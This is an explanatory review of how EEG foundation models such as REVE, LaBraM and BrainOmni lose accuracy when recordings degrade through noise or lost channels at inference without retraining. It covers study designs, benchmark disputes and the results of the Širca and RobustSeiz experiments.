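# Robustness of neural foundation models to signal degradation at inference without retraining

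## Models trained on brain recordings, and how those recordings deteriorate

Neural foundation models are large networks pretrained on recordings of brain activity, mostly electroencephalography (EEG), and then adapted to tasks such as sleep staging or seizure detection. Researchers usually measure the accuracy of these models on clean, curated recordings. In a hospital ward or a home, the signal gets worse over the hours as electrodes dry out, slip or come off, and there is rarely a chance to retrain the model. Robustness at inference, when a trained model is in use, is how much of its accuracy the model keeps under these conditions.

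### What EEG measures

EEG measures voltages on the scalp produced by currents in the cortex, the outer layer of the brain. When thousands of neighbouring nerve cells are active together, their currents add up to an electric field strong enough to reach the scalp. The skull weakens and blurs that field, so each electrode picks up a mixture of signals from a fairly wide area, and the voltage is tens of microvolts (millionths of a volt).

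A channel records the voltage between an electrode and a reference, which may be an earlobe, the bone behind the ear, or the average of all the electrodes. In a bipolar recording, it records the voltage between two electrodes on the scalp. The montage is the set of electrode positions together with the reference scheme. Most laboratories place electrodes by the international 10–20 system, which spaces them at 10% or 20% of the distance between landmarks on the skull and names them by region and side, so that O1 is at the back left and Cz is on the crown. Montages still vary widely, and public datasets range from two channels to well over a hundred. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) point out in *CBraMod* that even the same electrode gives a different trace under a different reference.

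Electrodes on the head also pick up voltages from sources other than the brain, and most of these are stronger than the brain's own signal. The eyeball has a steady voltage between its front and back, so a blink causes a slow swing of a hundred microvolts or more at the forehead electrodes. Muscles of the jaw, scalp and neck add a fast, irregular signal from about 20 Hz upwards. Mains wiring adds a hum at 50 Hz, or 60 Hz in North America. A narrow "notch" filter can remove the hum, which is at a single frequency. Eye and muscle signals are harder to remove because they overlap in frequency with the brain's rhythms. *NeuroRVQ* (Barmpas, Lee and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual bands for these rhythms: delta (0.5–4 Hz), theta (4–8 Hz), alpha (8–13 Hz), beta (13–30 Hz) and gamma above that.

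### How a recording goes bad

*Beyond Accuracy* (Širca, Alimardani and colleagues, 2026) lists drifting impedance, drying gel, movement and failed channels as the everyday causes of poor signal. Each affects the recording differently.

Most electrodes need a conductive gel between metal and skin. As the gel dries, the impedance of the contact (its opposition to current) rises, which degrades the recording mostly through interference. The body picks up mains hum, which the amplifier removes by cancelling whatever is common to an electrode and its reference. If one of the two contacts has a much higher impedance than the other, the cancellation fails and hum appears in that channel, along with more random noise and slow baseline drift. The brain signal itself hardly weakens, because modern amplifiers draw almost no current.

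An electrode that comes off leaves the amplifier with an open input. Depending on the equipment, the trace goes flat, jumps to the end of the amplifier's range or fills with large hum. If the reference electrode comes off, every channel is corrupted at once. Using the average of all channels as the reference also spreads errors between channels. In a 20-channel recording, an error of 100 microvolts at one electrode adds an error of 5 microvolts, with the opposite sign, to each of the others.

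Movement pulls on electrodes and cables. A small shift of an electrode against the skin changes the voltage at the contact and causes an abrupt step or "pop", usually in one channel, while a swinging cable causes slow waves in several. The muscles that produce the movement add their own noise. If the cap slides a centimetre or two, the traces may look normal but come from the wrong places on the scalp.

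Wrong filter settings are also hard to spot, because the result looks clean. A high-pass filter set at 2 Hz instead of the usual 0.3 or 0.5 Hz removes much of the slow activity that marks deep sleep. A low-pass filter set too low removes fast activity and can smooth the remaining muscle noise until it resembles a beta rhythm.

### How a neural foundation model is built

Labelled EEG is scarce, and datasets differ in length and number of electrodes, so researchers usually cut each channel into short patches and train the model on unlabelled recordings first. *Large Brain Model for Learning Generic Representations with Tremendous EEG Data* (Jiang, Zhao and Lu, 2024) introduced LaBraM, which uses one-second patches of 200 values each. Four seconds from 64 electrodes make 256 patches. A small network turns each patch into a vector and adds information about which electrode and second it came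 from. A transformer then uses attention to update each vector repeatedly with information from the others.

In masked pretraining, the network has to fill in hidden patches of the recording. REVE's recipe, which *EEGDash Corpus* (2026) repeats from scratch, hides 55% of each ten-second sample in contiguous blocks. El Ouahidi, Lys and colleagues (2025), in *REVE*, chose blocks because neighbouring patches are similar, so a network could fill scattered gaps too easily from the patches beside them. They trained their network to predict the missing waveform by minimising the average absolute error. They preferred this to the squared error, which gives more weight to outliers in a noisy signal.

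Jiang and colleagues found that training did not converge when the model had to produce raw waveforms, so they first trained a codebook, a list of learned vectors that works somewhat like a vocabulary. Each patch receives the code of the nearest vector, and a decoder is trained to recover the amplitude and phase of the patch's frequencies from these codes. The transformer then predicts the codes of hidden patches during the main pretraining.

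The pretraining recordings also have faults. Wang and colleagues used a large clinical collection from Temple University Hospital, which they say contains substantial unmarked noise, artifacts (signals that do not come from the brain) and faulty channels. They discarded every thirty-second window with any value above 100 microvolts. This and other cuts left a little over 9,000 of the 27,062 hours. El Ouahidi and colleagues kept such windows and clipped only the most extreme values.

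*EEG-JEPA* (2026) makes the more basic objection that a network trained to restore noisy waveforms may learn predictable background activity, equipment effects and artifacts along with the brain signal. It proposes training the network to predict internal representations of the hidden parts of the signal instead. With the same network, data and training time, and with frozen weights, this raised average balanced accuracy over 14 tasks from 40.49% to 50.42%. Balanced accuracy gives each class equal weight, however common it is. Barmpas and colleagues argue nearly the opposite, that faithful reconstruction preserves weak features that share frequencies with noise, and that later training can pick out the useful ones. When they tried different components for turning signal into codes, the more faithful ones gave higher accuracy on the final tasks.

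After pretraining, developers attach a classifier, called the head, and train on labelled examples of the task. Full fine-tuning trains all the weights, while head-only adaptation trains only the head and keeps the pretrained weights frozen. El Ouahidi and colleagues train the head first, then all the weights. The head is usually small. In the tests by Širca and colleagues, LaBraM's head has 201 parameters (adjustable numbers) on a two-class task, but CBraMod's has 41 million, over eight times as many as the pretrained network it is attached to.

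### Six models and a small baseline

The main difference between the following models, for the purposes of robustness, is how each one takes in channels.

BIOT (2023) has 3.2 million parameters and splits each channel into segments. It learned from clinical EEG and heart recordings by a contrastive method, which trains a network to give similar vectors to related pieces of data and dissimilar vectors to the rest. The model was pretrained on bipolar channels, which Barmpas and colleagues had to map to standard electrode positions before testing it on their tasks.

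LaBraM and NeuroRVQ identify each channel by its electrode name, using a learned vector for each name. Jiang and colleagues trained LaBraM on about 2,500 hours of EEG and built it in three sizes, with 5.8, 46 and 369 million parameters. Only the smallest is publicly available, according to *MAGE* (2026). NeuroRVQ, with 5.9 million parameters, extends the codebook idea by analysing each patch at four time scales, with separate codebooks for each scale, to preserve fast activity that a single codebook tends to lose.

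CBraMod (4.9 million parameters) does not use electrode names and instead gets position information from a sliding filter over neighbouring patches. Half of its attention compares channels within the same second, and the other half compares seconds within the same channel. Its pretraining used a single fixed set of 19 channels.

REVE and BrainOmni use the physical position of each sensor. REVE, the largest of the six at 69 million parameters, computes a position code from three-dimensional coordinates and time. El Ouahidi and colleagues trained it on over 60,000 hours of recordings from about 25,000 people. They added random noise to the coordinates to allow for differences in head size and sensor placement, and their masking hid some channels entirely. BrainOmni (38 million parameters) learned from 1,997 hours of EEG and 656 hours of magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records the magnetic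 fields of the same currents. Xiao, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *BrainOmni*, give the network the position, orientation and type of every sensor, and compress any number of channels into a fixed number of "latent sources". While training this stage, they dropped a quarter of the channels at random and required the network to reconstruct every channel.

Many comparisons use EEGNet, a small convolutional network from 2018, as the baseline. It learns each task from scratch. The version that Širca and colleagues use has about 3,400 parameters, some 20,000 times fewer than REVE.

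### The dispute over accuracy on clean recordings

Researchers disagree about how much pretraining helps, even when the signal is intact. Širca and colleagues compared the six models with EEGNet on ten datasets, testing only on people whose recordings were not used in training on the task, and called the gains modest.

| Model | Full fine-tuning | Head-only adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| NeuroRVQ | 0.707 | 0.451 |
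| REVE | 0.688 | 0.633 |
| CBraMod | 0.672 | 0.557 |
| BrainOmni | 0.664 | 0.583 |
| LaBraM | 0.651 | 0.432 |
| EEGNet (trained from scratch) | 0.647 | – |
| BIOT | 0.459 | 0.438 |

*Average balanced accuracy on ten clean datasets, from Širca and colleagues.*

Only NeuroRVQ, REVE and CBraMod beat EEGNet by a statistically significant margin, and no model with frozen weights matched it. Developers tend to report wider gaps. REVE's developers, El Ouahidi and colleagues, report averages over nine tasks of 0.715 for REVE and 0.594 for EEGNet, with the EEGNet results taken from earlier studies. On four-class motor imagery (imagined movement) from the PhysioNet archive, they report 0.648 for REVE and 0.581 for EEGNet, but Širca and colleagues measured 0.496 and 0.528, which reverses the order. Data splits and training procedures evidently matter as much as the choice of model.

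*Benchmarking EEG Foundation Models at Scale* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, September 2026) reported a much larger comparison, with results more favourable to foundation models. It released EEG-Arena, which covers 30 foundation models and 25 supervised baselines on 57 tasks from 23 datasets. Foundation models beat strong supervised baselines on most tasks, with the clearest advantage on recordings that are not bipolar.

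The studies disagree partly because they aggregate results differently. Širca and colleagues average accuracies, while Chen and colleagues rank the models on each task by three measures of accuracy, combine these ranks, and average the result over tasks. Ranks don't show how large the differences between models are, so a model that led by one point on every task would top EEG-Arena but look barely better than EEGNet in a table of averages. "Modest gains" and "ahead on most tasks" can therefore both be true.

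The two studies also compare different models. EEG-Arena includes baselines designed for sleep, epilepsy or motor imagery, which makes it a harder test than EEGNet alone. It also tests 30 foundation models, which gives them more chances to produce a winner, and of its four leaders on non-bipolar recordings only REVE is among the six above. Both teams have some stake in the results, since HEAR-large, another of those four leaders, comes from the group behind EEG-Arena, and two of NeuroRVQ's developers co-authored the Širca study. NeuroRVQ was also pretrained on recordings from two of the ten tasks, an overlap that EEG-Arena excludes from its rankings. This overlap can hardly explain NeuroRVQ's lead, because on those two tasks the model tied with EEGNet or beat it by one point.

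The input format can strongly affect how well BIOT performs. BIOT failed to learn almost every task in the Širca comparison, where most recordings were not bipolar. Chen and colleagues rank models separately on bipolar and non-bipolar recordings, and versions of BIOT have the best average rank on the bipolar ones.

The mix of tasks probably matters most. In Širca and colleagues' scores, NeuroRVQ leads EEGNet by 13 and 9 points on the two sleep datasets, but by 0 to 7 points on the four movement and motor-imagery tasks. Five of their ten datasets involve either movement or event-related potentials, the brain's brief responses to a stimulus. Maye-Lasserre, Nguyen and Simidjievski (2026) found a similar pattern in *Promises & Perils of EEG Foundation Models*, where they compared 23 frozen pretrained encoders with randomly initialised copies of the same encoders. Pretraining raised Cohen's kappa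 (0 at chance, 1 for perfect agreement) by 0.162 on sleep staging and 0.105 on clinical tasks, but by only 0.029 on motor imagery. It added nothing on event-related potentials, where a supervised EEGNet stayed far ahead.

The benefit of pretraining also depends on the amount of labelled data. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned ten models and trained the same architectures from scratch for comparison. The average benefit of pretraining was 0.4% with 2% of the labelled examples and 8.2% with all of them. *Are EEG Foundation Models Worth It?* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that fine-tuned foundation models performed well where data were plentiful. Where data were scarce, they often did not significantly outperform compact networks, or even classical decoders that use no neural network.

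## What an inference-only robustness test is

An inference-only test measures how much accuracy a trained system loses when only its input gets worse. Researchers train the system once on clean recordings, freeze it, run it on clean and degraded versions of the same test recordings, and compare the scores.

### The definition

Mohammadi and Zarei (2026), in *RobustSeiz*, a framework for testing seizure detectors, give a formal definition. In slightly simplified notation, it is:

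ΔM(θ) = M(f ∘ T; D) − M(f; D)

Here f is the whole system: the preprocessing (such as filtering and normalization), the network, and any post-processing (such as a threshold that turns probabilities into alarms). All of it stays fixed. D is the set of test recordings, and M is the metric, for example balanced accuracy.

T is the perturbation, a defined change to the recording such as added noise or a lost channel. The sign ∘ means that T is applied first, then f. T depends on a severity, θ, and a random seed, ξ. For added noise, θ is usually the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), signal power divided by noise power, in decibels. At 0 dB the two powers are equal, and lower values mean more noise. The seed starts the random-number generator. The same seed always produces the same noise, so another laboratory can repeat the test exactly.

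Suppose a model has a balanced accuracy of 0.70 on clean recordings and 0.58 at 0 dB. Then ΔM is −0.12, a loss of 12 percentage points. For a metric such as false alarms per day, where lower is better, a positive ΔM means the system got worse.

The steps are:

1. Choose test recordings that played no part in training or tuning the system.
2. Freeze the system and score it on these recordings as they are.
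3. Fix the type of perturbation, the severities and the seed.
4. Apply the perturbation to the recordings, leaving the labels unchanged.
5. Run the same system on the result, score it in the same way, and subtract the clean score.
6. Repeat for each severity.

The choice of recordings can rule out many comparisons. Mohammadi and Zarei had four detectors and three datasets, but accepted only eight of the twelve possible pairs. In two of the rejected pairs, the detector had already been trained on the dataset. In the other two, the detector needed a separate channel for each electrode, but the dataset had bipolar channels, which record the difference between two electrodes. The 18 bipolar channels do not hold enough information to recover the original 19 electrode channels.

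Because the labels stay unchanged, a seizure still counts as a seizure when noise has hidden it. When the degradation is extreme, the test therefore includes some performance loss that no expert or model could avoid.

Severity describes how much the signal is changed, which may not match how hard the task becomes. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that combine images and text, notes that such tests often assume more distortion always makes the input harder. Some perturbations have no natural order of severity. For example, Mohammadi and Zarei test filters that keep 1–40 Hz and 0.5–25 Hz. The first removes more slow activity and the second removes more fast activity, so which does more harm depends on the task and the detector.

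### Origins in image recognition

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, the best-known test of this kind. It consists of validation images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with 15 types of corruption applied at five severities each. The corruptions include noise, blur, weather such as snow and fog, and digital faults such as heavy JPEG compression.

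They first measure a network's error rate on clean images, then on images with each corruption at each severity. For each corruption, they add up the errors over the five severities and divide by the total for AlexNet, a network from 2012, because some corruptions are harder than others. The average of these ratios over the 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error (mCE), with AlexNet at 100%. A relative version subtracts each network's clean error first, so it measures only the decline, as ΔM does.

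A network can improve on one of these scores and get worse on the other. ResNet-50, a later network than AlexNet, had an mCE of 76.7% and a clean error rate of 23.9%, compared with AlexNet's 43.5%. Its relative score was 105%, which means corruption raised its error rate slightly more than AlexNet's. ResNet-50 did better on corrupted images mainly because it was more accurate overall.

ImageNet-C has become less informative as training sets have grown. Today's vision models learn from hundreds of millions of web images, and *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) shows that many of these images already contain the kinds of blur, noise and compression that ImageNet-C tests. A good score may therefore reflect exposure to these corruptions in training. *LAION-C* instead uses six artificial distortions that rarely occur on the web, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of other pictures.

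Researchers still use the older corruptions to study foundation models. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, applied nine of them to six models from OpenAI's CLIP and Meta's DINOv2 families. Averaged over severities, one CLIP model's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 68.4% to 59.0% under glass blur, but only to 67.3% under changes in contrast. A DINOv2 model with a trained classifier started at 86.6% and lost at most 4.4 points. Model size had no consistent effect. The larger CLIP models were generally less robust than the smaller ones, but the larger DINOv2 model was more robust.

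Liu and colleagues also propose a measure that needs no labels. A foundation model turns each image into a vector, and the measure is the radius of the smallest ball containing the vectors of all the perturbed versions of an image. Accuracy fell roughly linearly as this radius grew. Once researchers have measured that relationship on labelled images, they can use it to predict accuracy losses on unlabelled ones.

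### How it differs from similar procedures

"Robustness" can also refer to the results of four other procedures.

**Training on noisy data** changes the model as well as the input. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the ImageNet-C corruptions because the test results would then overstate the network's robustness to other corruptions. They cite earlier work where fine-tuning on one type of blur did not help enough with other types. They allow training with other distortions and provide four extra corruptions for tuning.

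For neural foundation models, "trained on clean data" usually refers only to training on the task. The pretraining recordings also had faults. Pretraining for REVE and BrainOmni included missing channels, so a test with missing channels is not entirely new to them.

**Test-time adaptation** adjusts a deployed model using the unlabelled data it receives. *Test-Time Adaptation for EEG Foundation Models* (Lee, Pradeepkumar and Sun, 2026) compares three methods with a frozen model. Tent adjusts the scaling parameters of the network's normalization layers to make its predictions more confident. T3A rebuilds only the classifier, using averages of the features assigned to each class. SHOT first collects all the target recordings and then retrains the part of the network that extracts features.

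*NeuroTTT* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) can update all the model's weights for each new sample. The model takes one training step on a task that needs no human label, such as detecting whether the front and back channels are swapped. It then makes its prediction and either resets the weights or keeps them for the next sample.

Lee and colleagues report the adapted model's score minus the frozen model's score on the same recordings, whereas ΔM compares a single system's scores on two versions of the data.

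**Adversarial testing** also leaves the model frozen, but searches for the small change that does that model the most harm. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as the average accuracy over a set of common faults, and adversarial robustness as the lowest accuracy over all changes below a given size.

Mohammadi and Zarei include an adversarial test as a separate family. They use the detector's own gradients to choose whether to raise or lower each value. In one example, changing a seizure-free window by 5% of each channel's standard deviation raised EEGNet's seizure probability from 0.05 to 0.89, although the traces before and after looked almost identical. A drying electrode is very unlikely to produce such a pattern, so the result mainly shows how close the detector's decision was to changing. Each detector also receives its own perturbation, so the test is a poor way to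 compare detectors on identical inputs.

**Testing at a new hospital or on a new device** changes many things at once, including the patients, the equipment and the people who label the recordings. EventNet, one of the detectors in *RobustSeiz*, had an F1 score of 0.71 on recordings from Temple University Hospital and 0.46 on recordings from Siena, without any added damage. (F1 combines the share of seizures found with the share of alarms that were correct.) There is no version of the Siena recordings with Temple's patients or equipment, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from signal quality.

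Studies also differ in how unfamiliar the test data are to the model. Lee and colleagues count a dataset as out-of-distribution if most of the models were not pretrained on it. They still train the classifier on other patients from the same dataset, which makes the test easier than one on data from a new hospital.

### Is a system frozen if it rescales every recording?

Many systems z-score each recording, which means they subtract each channel's mean and divide by its standard deviation. The model's weights stay the same, but the scaling values change with every recording.

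Mohammadi and Zarei count this as part of the frozen system, and two of their four detectors work this way. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Feature Riemannian Hypergraph for Online Test-Time Adaptation*, instead class re-estimating such statistics from test data as test-time adaptation. Their decoder keeps a buffer of recent samples and realigns it whenever a new one arrives.

Letting a network use information from other test images can have a large effect on its score. On ImageNet-C, a network's response to an image normally depends on that image alone. In *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020) replaced the averages and variances that ResNet-50 had stored during training to normalize its internal signals with values from the corrupted images. Its mean corruption error (mCE) fell from 76.7% to 62.2%,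 with no labels and no change to the trained weights. The benefit vanished for networks pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram images, so it may not carry over to foundation models.

A workable rule is to call a system frozen if no training step changes its weights and its output for a recording depends only on that recording. The rule allows z-scoring each recording, because the same recording still always gives the same output. A system that carries a buffer over from earlier recordings is not frozen, and neither is one that takes a training step on each sample, even if it resets its weights afterwards.

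The length of the recording matters too. If a system z-scores 24 hours of EEG as a whole, an electrode that fails in the evening changes the scaling of the morning's data, which could not happen in live monitoring.

Studies should state how they normalize, because rescaling can hide some faults and make others worse. If a channel's amplitude halves, z-scoring removes the change. If noise as strong as the signal enters the channel, the standard deviation rises by a factor of √2, so the brain signal reaches the network at about 71% of its usual size.

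### The design of the Širca study

Širca and colleagues applied an inference-only test to the six foundation models and EEGNet. To their knowledge, nobody had systematically tested existing neural foundation models this way. Their ten datasets cover movement, motor imagery, responses to visual stimuli, working memory, open versus closed eyes, sleep staging and seizure detection. Each dataset has 14 to 151 people and 2 to 78 channels.

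For each dataset, the team divided the people into ten groups and trained every model ten times, holding out one group for testing each time. They saved each trained model as a checkpoint and tested it on the clean recordings and under every perturbation. Seven models, ten datasets and ten groups gave 700 checkpoints, and the foundation models with head-only adaptation added another 600.

| Perturbation | Settings |
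|---|---|
| White noise (equal power at all frequencies) on every channel | 10, 5, 0, −3, −5 and −15 dB |
| Pink noise (stronger at low frequencies) on every channel | 10, 5, 0, −3 and −5 dB |
| Random loss of channels | 10%, 30% or 50% chance for each channel |
| Loss of a whole region | Task-related region or control region |
| White noise in one region | 5 or −3 dB, in either region |

*Perturbations in the study by Širca and colleagues.*

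All models received the same noise samples and lost the same channels. The regional tests check whether a model depends on the parts of the scalp where the relevant signal should be. In the movement tasks, for example, the task-related region lies over and just behind the motor areas, and the control region is the forehead and the middle of the back of the head.

The design limits the test's coverage in two ways. The team referenced every recording to the average of its channels before adding damage, so a simulated fault stays in its own channel, whereas a real one would spread to the others through the reference. The two sleep datasets have only two and four channels, so the team left them out of the random-loss tests and the main averages, which cover the other eight datasets.

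The team also excluded BIOT from the robustness analysis, because the accuracy of a model that performs at chance can hardly fall further. BIOT's balanced accuracy was exactly at chance on both the two-class visual task (0.500) and six-class sleep staging (0.167). It did learn a few tasks, however. On the other sleep dataset it reached 0.695, ahead of EEGNet's 0.605, so the exclusion leaves out some cases where a robustness score would have been meaningful.

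The whole workload took 875.9 hours on a single Nvidia H100 GPU, with 838.5 hours spent on training and 37.4 on inference. BrainOmni took 588 of the training hours, and EEGNet took fewer than five. The inference hours include the clean runs and every perturbation, for both fully fine-tuned and head-only models.

This difference in computing time explains much of the method's appeal. Retraining every model for each of the table's 20 degraded conditions would take about 16,800 GPU-hours at the same rate, or nearly two years on one GPU. With frozen models, each extra condition takes less than two hours for all the models and datasets together.

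Researchers can also test someone else's model without access to its training data. Mohammadi and Zarei trained only one of their four detectors and used released weights for the rest. Their 444 runs took about 590 hours on CPUs alone. Leaving out training saves computation, but it also meant that Širca and colleagues could not determine whether training with added noise would close the gaps they found between models.

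## Added noise

Added noise is the simplest perturbation to produce because one number, the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), sets its strength. SNR depends on how researchers measure the signal, so two studies can report the same SNR but degrade their recordings by different amounts.

### White and pink noise

Širca and colleagues produce white noise, which is equally strong at all frequencies, by drawing a separate random number from a normal distribution for each channel at each time point. For pink noise, they apply a Fourier transform to white noise, divide the amplitude at each frequency *f* by √*f*, and convert the result back into a waveform. Power is the square of amplitude, so the power of pink noise is proportional to 1/*f*.

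Apart from BrainOmni, the models receive EEG filtered to 0.5–45 Hz, and the noise goes through the same filter. Within that range, the two kinds of noise cover the brain's rhythms very differently:

| Band | White noise | Pink noise |
|---|---|---|
| Delta (0.5–4 Hz) | 8% | 46% |
| Theta (4–8 Hz) | 9% | 15% |
| Alpha (8–13 Hz) | 11% | 11% |
| Beta (13–30 Hz) | 38% | 19% |
| Gamma (30–45 Hz) | 34% | 9% |

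*Share of the noise power in each band, calculated for an ideal filter.*

Pink noise is closer to the natural background of EEG and to the slow noise of a drying electrode. Both kinds are unrealistic in that the noise in each channel is independent of the noise in the others, whereas real muscle activity or mains hum reaches many electrodes at once. Širca and colleagues acknowledge that their pink noise may therefore do less harm than real biological noise.

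### The recipe

For a trial with C channels and T time points, the steps are:

1. Subtract each channel's mean, square all the values, and average them over every channel and time point. This gives the signal power: P_s = (1/CT) Σ (X_c,t − X̄_c)².
2. Calculate the noise power: P_n = P_s / 10^(SNR/10).
3. Rescale the noise in each channel to a mean of zero and a variance of one, multiply it by √P_n, and add it to the recording.

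At −5 dB, the ratio of signal power to noise power is 10^(−0.5), or 0.316, so the noise has 3.16 times the power of the signal. If the signal has a root-mean-square (RMS) amplitude, the square root of its power, of 20 microvolts, the noise has an RMS amplitude of 35.6 microvolts and the sum of the two has about 41. At −15 dB, the lowest level in the study, the noise has nearly 32 times the signal's power.

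"Signal" here means everything in the original recording, including muscle activity, eye movements and amplifier noise. As Širca and colleagues point out, the stated signal-to-noise ratios are therefore relative to the original recordings. If half of a recording's power comes from the brain, adding noise at a stated 0 dB leaves three parts noise to one part brain activity, a true ratio of −4.8 dB. The models can still be compared with each other because they all start from the same recordings.

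Scaling the noise to each trial's power adds more noise to trials with large blinks. Seizures also often raise the amplitude of the EEG, and when they do, seizure trials receive more noise than non-seizure trials. A model that responds to overall amplitude could then use the added noise to help detect seizures.

### Why SNRs from different studies don't match

The recipe above pools power over all channels, so every channel receives the same amount of noise. If two channels have RMS amplitudes of 30 and 10 microvolts, their average power is 500 square microvolts, and at 0 dB each receives noise with an RMS amplitude of 22.4 microvolts. The louder channel then has a signal-to-noise ratio of 2.6 dB and the quieter one has −7 dB. Setting the noise from each channel's own power would put both at 0 dB. Pooling therefore degrades quiet channels more than loud ones, and a blink recorded at the forehead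 can increase the noise added over the motor areas.

Some studies don't specify noise in decibels. *A Unified Framework for EEG-Video Emotion Recognition* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) adds noise whose standard deviation is a fraction λ of that of the whole input. The conversion is SNR = −20 log₁₀ λ, so the strongest noise it adds, λ = 0.5, gives an SNR of about 6 dB. This is fairly mild, since the noise has a quarter of the signal's power.

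At this mild level of noise, CBraMod's accuracy on a five-category task fell from 0.353 to 0.294. The test set had only 85 samples, each with two ratings to predict (how pleasant the emotion was and how intense), so the number of correct answers fell from 60 to 50 out of 170. Always guessing the most common category would score 0.300. Kim and colleagues also chose which version of the trained model to report by its accuracy on these same clean samples. This favours the clean score, so part of the drop may not be due to noise.

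Even when noise is added in the same way, its effect depends on its frequencies. In tests by Mohammadi and Zarei, white noise at 0 dB reduced one seizure detector's false alarms from about 74 to 47.5 per day, while mains hum set to the recording's RMS level reduced them only to 71.

The white noise also raised this detector's F1 score from 0.09 to 0.12, although the share of seizures it found fell from 0.76 to 0.66. Only 5% of its alarms on clean recordings were correct, so the drop in false alarms outweighed the missed seizures. A detector's F1 score can therefore rise under noise just because the detector has become less sensitive.

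### Losses at −5 dB

Širca and colleagues report detailed results at −5 dB for the fully fine-tuned models. The averages below again leave out the two sleep datasets.

| Model | Clean accuracy | White noise, −5 dB | Pink noise, −5 dB | White noise in task-related region, −3 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrainOmni | 0.667 | −6.3 | −9.8 | −2.0 |
| EEGNet | 0.659 | −11.9 | −12.7 | −7.2 |
| LaBraM | 0.651 | −12.4 | −14.2 | −7.3 |
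| CBraMod | 0.670 | −18.1 | −18.3 | −11.3 |
| NeuroRVQ | 0.707 | −19.6 | −22.4 | −9.0 |
| REVE | 0.693 | −20.1 | −21.0 | −6.5 |

*Average balanced accuracy on clean recordings, and change in percentage points, from Širca and colleagues. The clean averages are calculated from their results for each dataset.*

NeuroRVQ and REVE, the two most accurate models on clean recordings, lost the most under both kinds of noise. They and CBraMod did significantly worse than EEGNet, and only BrainOmni did significantly better. So pretraining on thousands of hours of EEG doesn't by itself make a model resistant to noise.

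Raw losses need checking against chance, because a model that already scores near chance has little to lose. A low starting score does not explain BrainOmni's lead, since it still averaged 0.604 under white noise, compared with 0.540 for EEGNet and 0.49 to 0.53 for the other four models. Guessing would average 0.406 on these tasks.

EEGNet's second place is less secure because it depends on one dataset. White noise raised its balanced accuracy on seizure detection by 9.6 points, from 0.708 to about 0.80. Without that dataset, EEGNet lost an average of 15.0 points and LaBraM lost 14.0. The seizure data come from only 14 people, and EEGNet's clean score varied greatly between patient groups. The gain may be due to chance, a shift in the model's tendency to classify signals as seizures, or the amplitude clue described above.

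Pink noise had the opposite effect on REVE, whose score on the same task fell by 37.3 points to about 0.42, which is worse than guessing. Unless that low score is also due to the small number of patients, REVE's answers still depended on whether there was a seizure, but in the wrong direction.

The extent to which noise disturbs a model internally is a poor predictor of how much accuracy it loses. Širca and colleagues mapped how REVE and NeuroRVQ distribute their attention over the electrodes. At −5 dB, REVE's attention was almost uniform and NeuroRVQ's patterns stayed fairly stable, yet both models lost about 20 points of accuracy.

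### Differences between tasks

| Task | Chance | BrainOmni, clean | BrainOmni, −5 dB | Other five models, −5 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movement, four classes (High-Gamma) | 0.250 | 0.585 | 0.500 | 0.255–0.298 |
| Motor imagery, two classes (OpenBMI) | 0.500 | 0.750 | 0.678 | 0.585–0.632 |
| Response to a visual stimulus | 0.500 | 0.723 | 0.621 | 0.543–0.596 |
| Eyes open or closed | 0.500 | 0.852 | 0.825 | 0.502–0.798 |
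| Seizure detection | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.536 | 0.559–0.804 |
| Sleep staging, six classes | 0.167 | 0.576 | 0.169 | 0.166–0.191 |
| Sleep staging, five classes | 0.200 | 0.727 | 0.222 | 0.194–0.204 |

*Balanced accuracy under white noise, calculated from the clean scores and losses in Širca and colleagues.*

Detecting whether the eyes are open or closed is one of the easier tasks under noise, probably because closing the eyes produces a strong alpha rhythm at the back of the head that lasts the whole four-second trial. By contrast, a response to a visual stimulus is brief, and the model has one second of EEG to detect it in.

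Tasks based on lasting rhythms don't always tolerate noise better than tasks based on brief waveforms. White noise harmed sleep staging more than any other task, even though sleep staging depends mainly on rhythms. Maye-Lasserre and colleagues showed this dependence by scrambling the waveforms in recordings while keeping the power at each frequency and the relationships between channels, then training EEGNet on the result. Its accuracy hardly changed on sleep staging but fell to chance on event-related potentials.

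Comparing white and pink noise can also show which signals a model uses. Movement and motor imagery change the rhythms between about 8 and 30 Hz, a range that contains 49% of the white noise but only 29% of the pink. A model that relies on these rhythms should therefore lose less under pink noise. Four of the six models did so on the High-Gamma movement task. But on the two PhysioNet tasks, which also involve movement and motor imagery, four of the six lost more under pink noise. EEGNet, for example, lost 16.8 points on movement under pink noise and 10.5 under white.

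Eye movements may be the reason. Širca and colleagues cite earlier work that found eye-movement contamination in the PhysioNet recordings, and pink noise masks these slow signals much more than white noise does. Some of the accuracy lost on these tasks may therefore have depended on eye movements rather than on activity in the motor areas.

### Noise in one region

In the regional tests by Širca and colleagues, noise at −3 dB in the task-related region lowered every model's performance more, on average, than noise at the same level in the control region. At 5 dB, noise in the control region lowered performance by less than 2 points.

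REVE moved from last place to second in this test. On the High-Gamma movement task, it lost 39.6 points when all channels were noisy, but 15.3 when only the central channels were. CBraMod lost about 34 points in both cases. REVE can apparently make better use of the electrodes that are still clean, which matters more when only a few contacts fail.

Noise in some channels can do more harm than noise in all of them. In the test with open and closed eyes, NeuroRVQ lost 6.3 points when every channel had noise at −5 dB, but 18.2 when only the task-related channels had weaker noise, at −3 dB. Noise in only some channels creates a contrast between noisy and clean regions, which NeuroRVQ may treat as a difference in brain activity.

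### Is the signal really gone?

Širca and colleagues divide the noise levels into two ranges. At 5 to 10 dB, which they call "model-limited", the models' scores remain clearly different, so the choice of model matters. At −3 dB and below, which they call "signal-limited", most models converge on a minimum score that depends on the task. They conclude that noise dominates in this range regardless of architecture.

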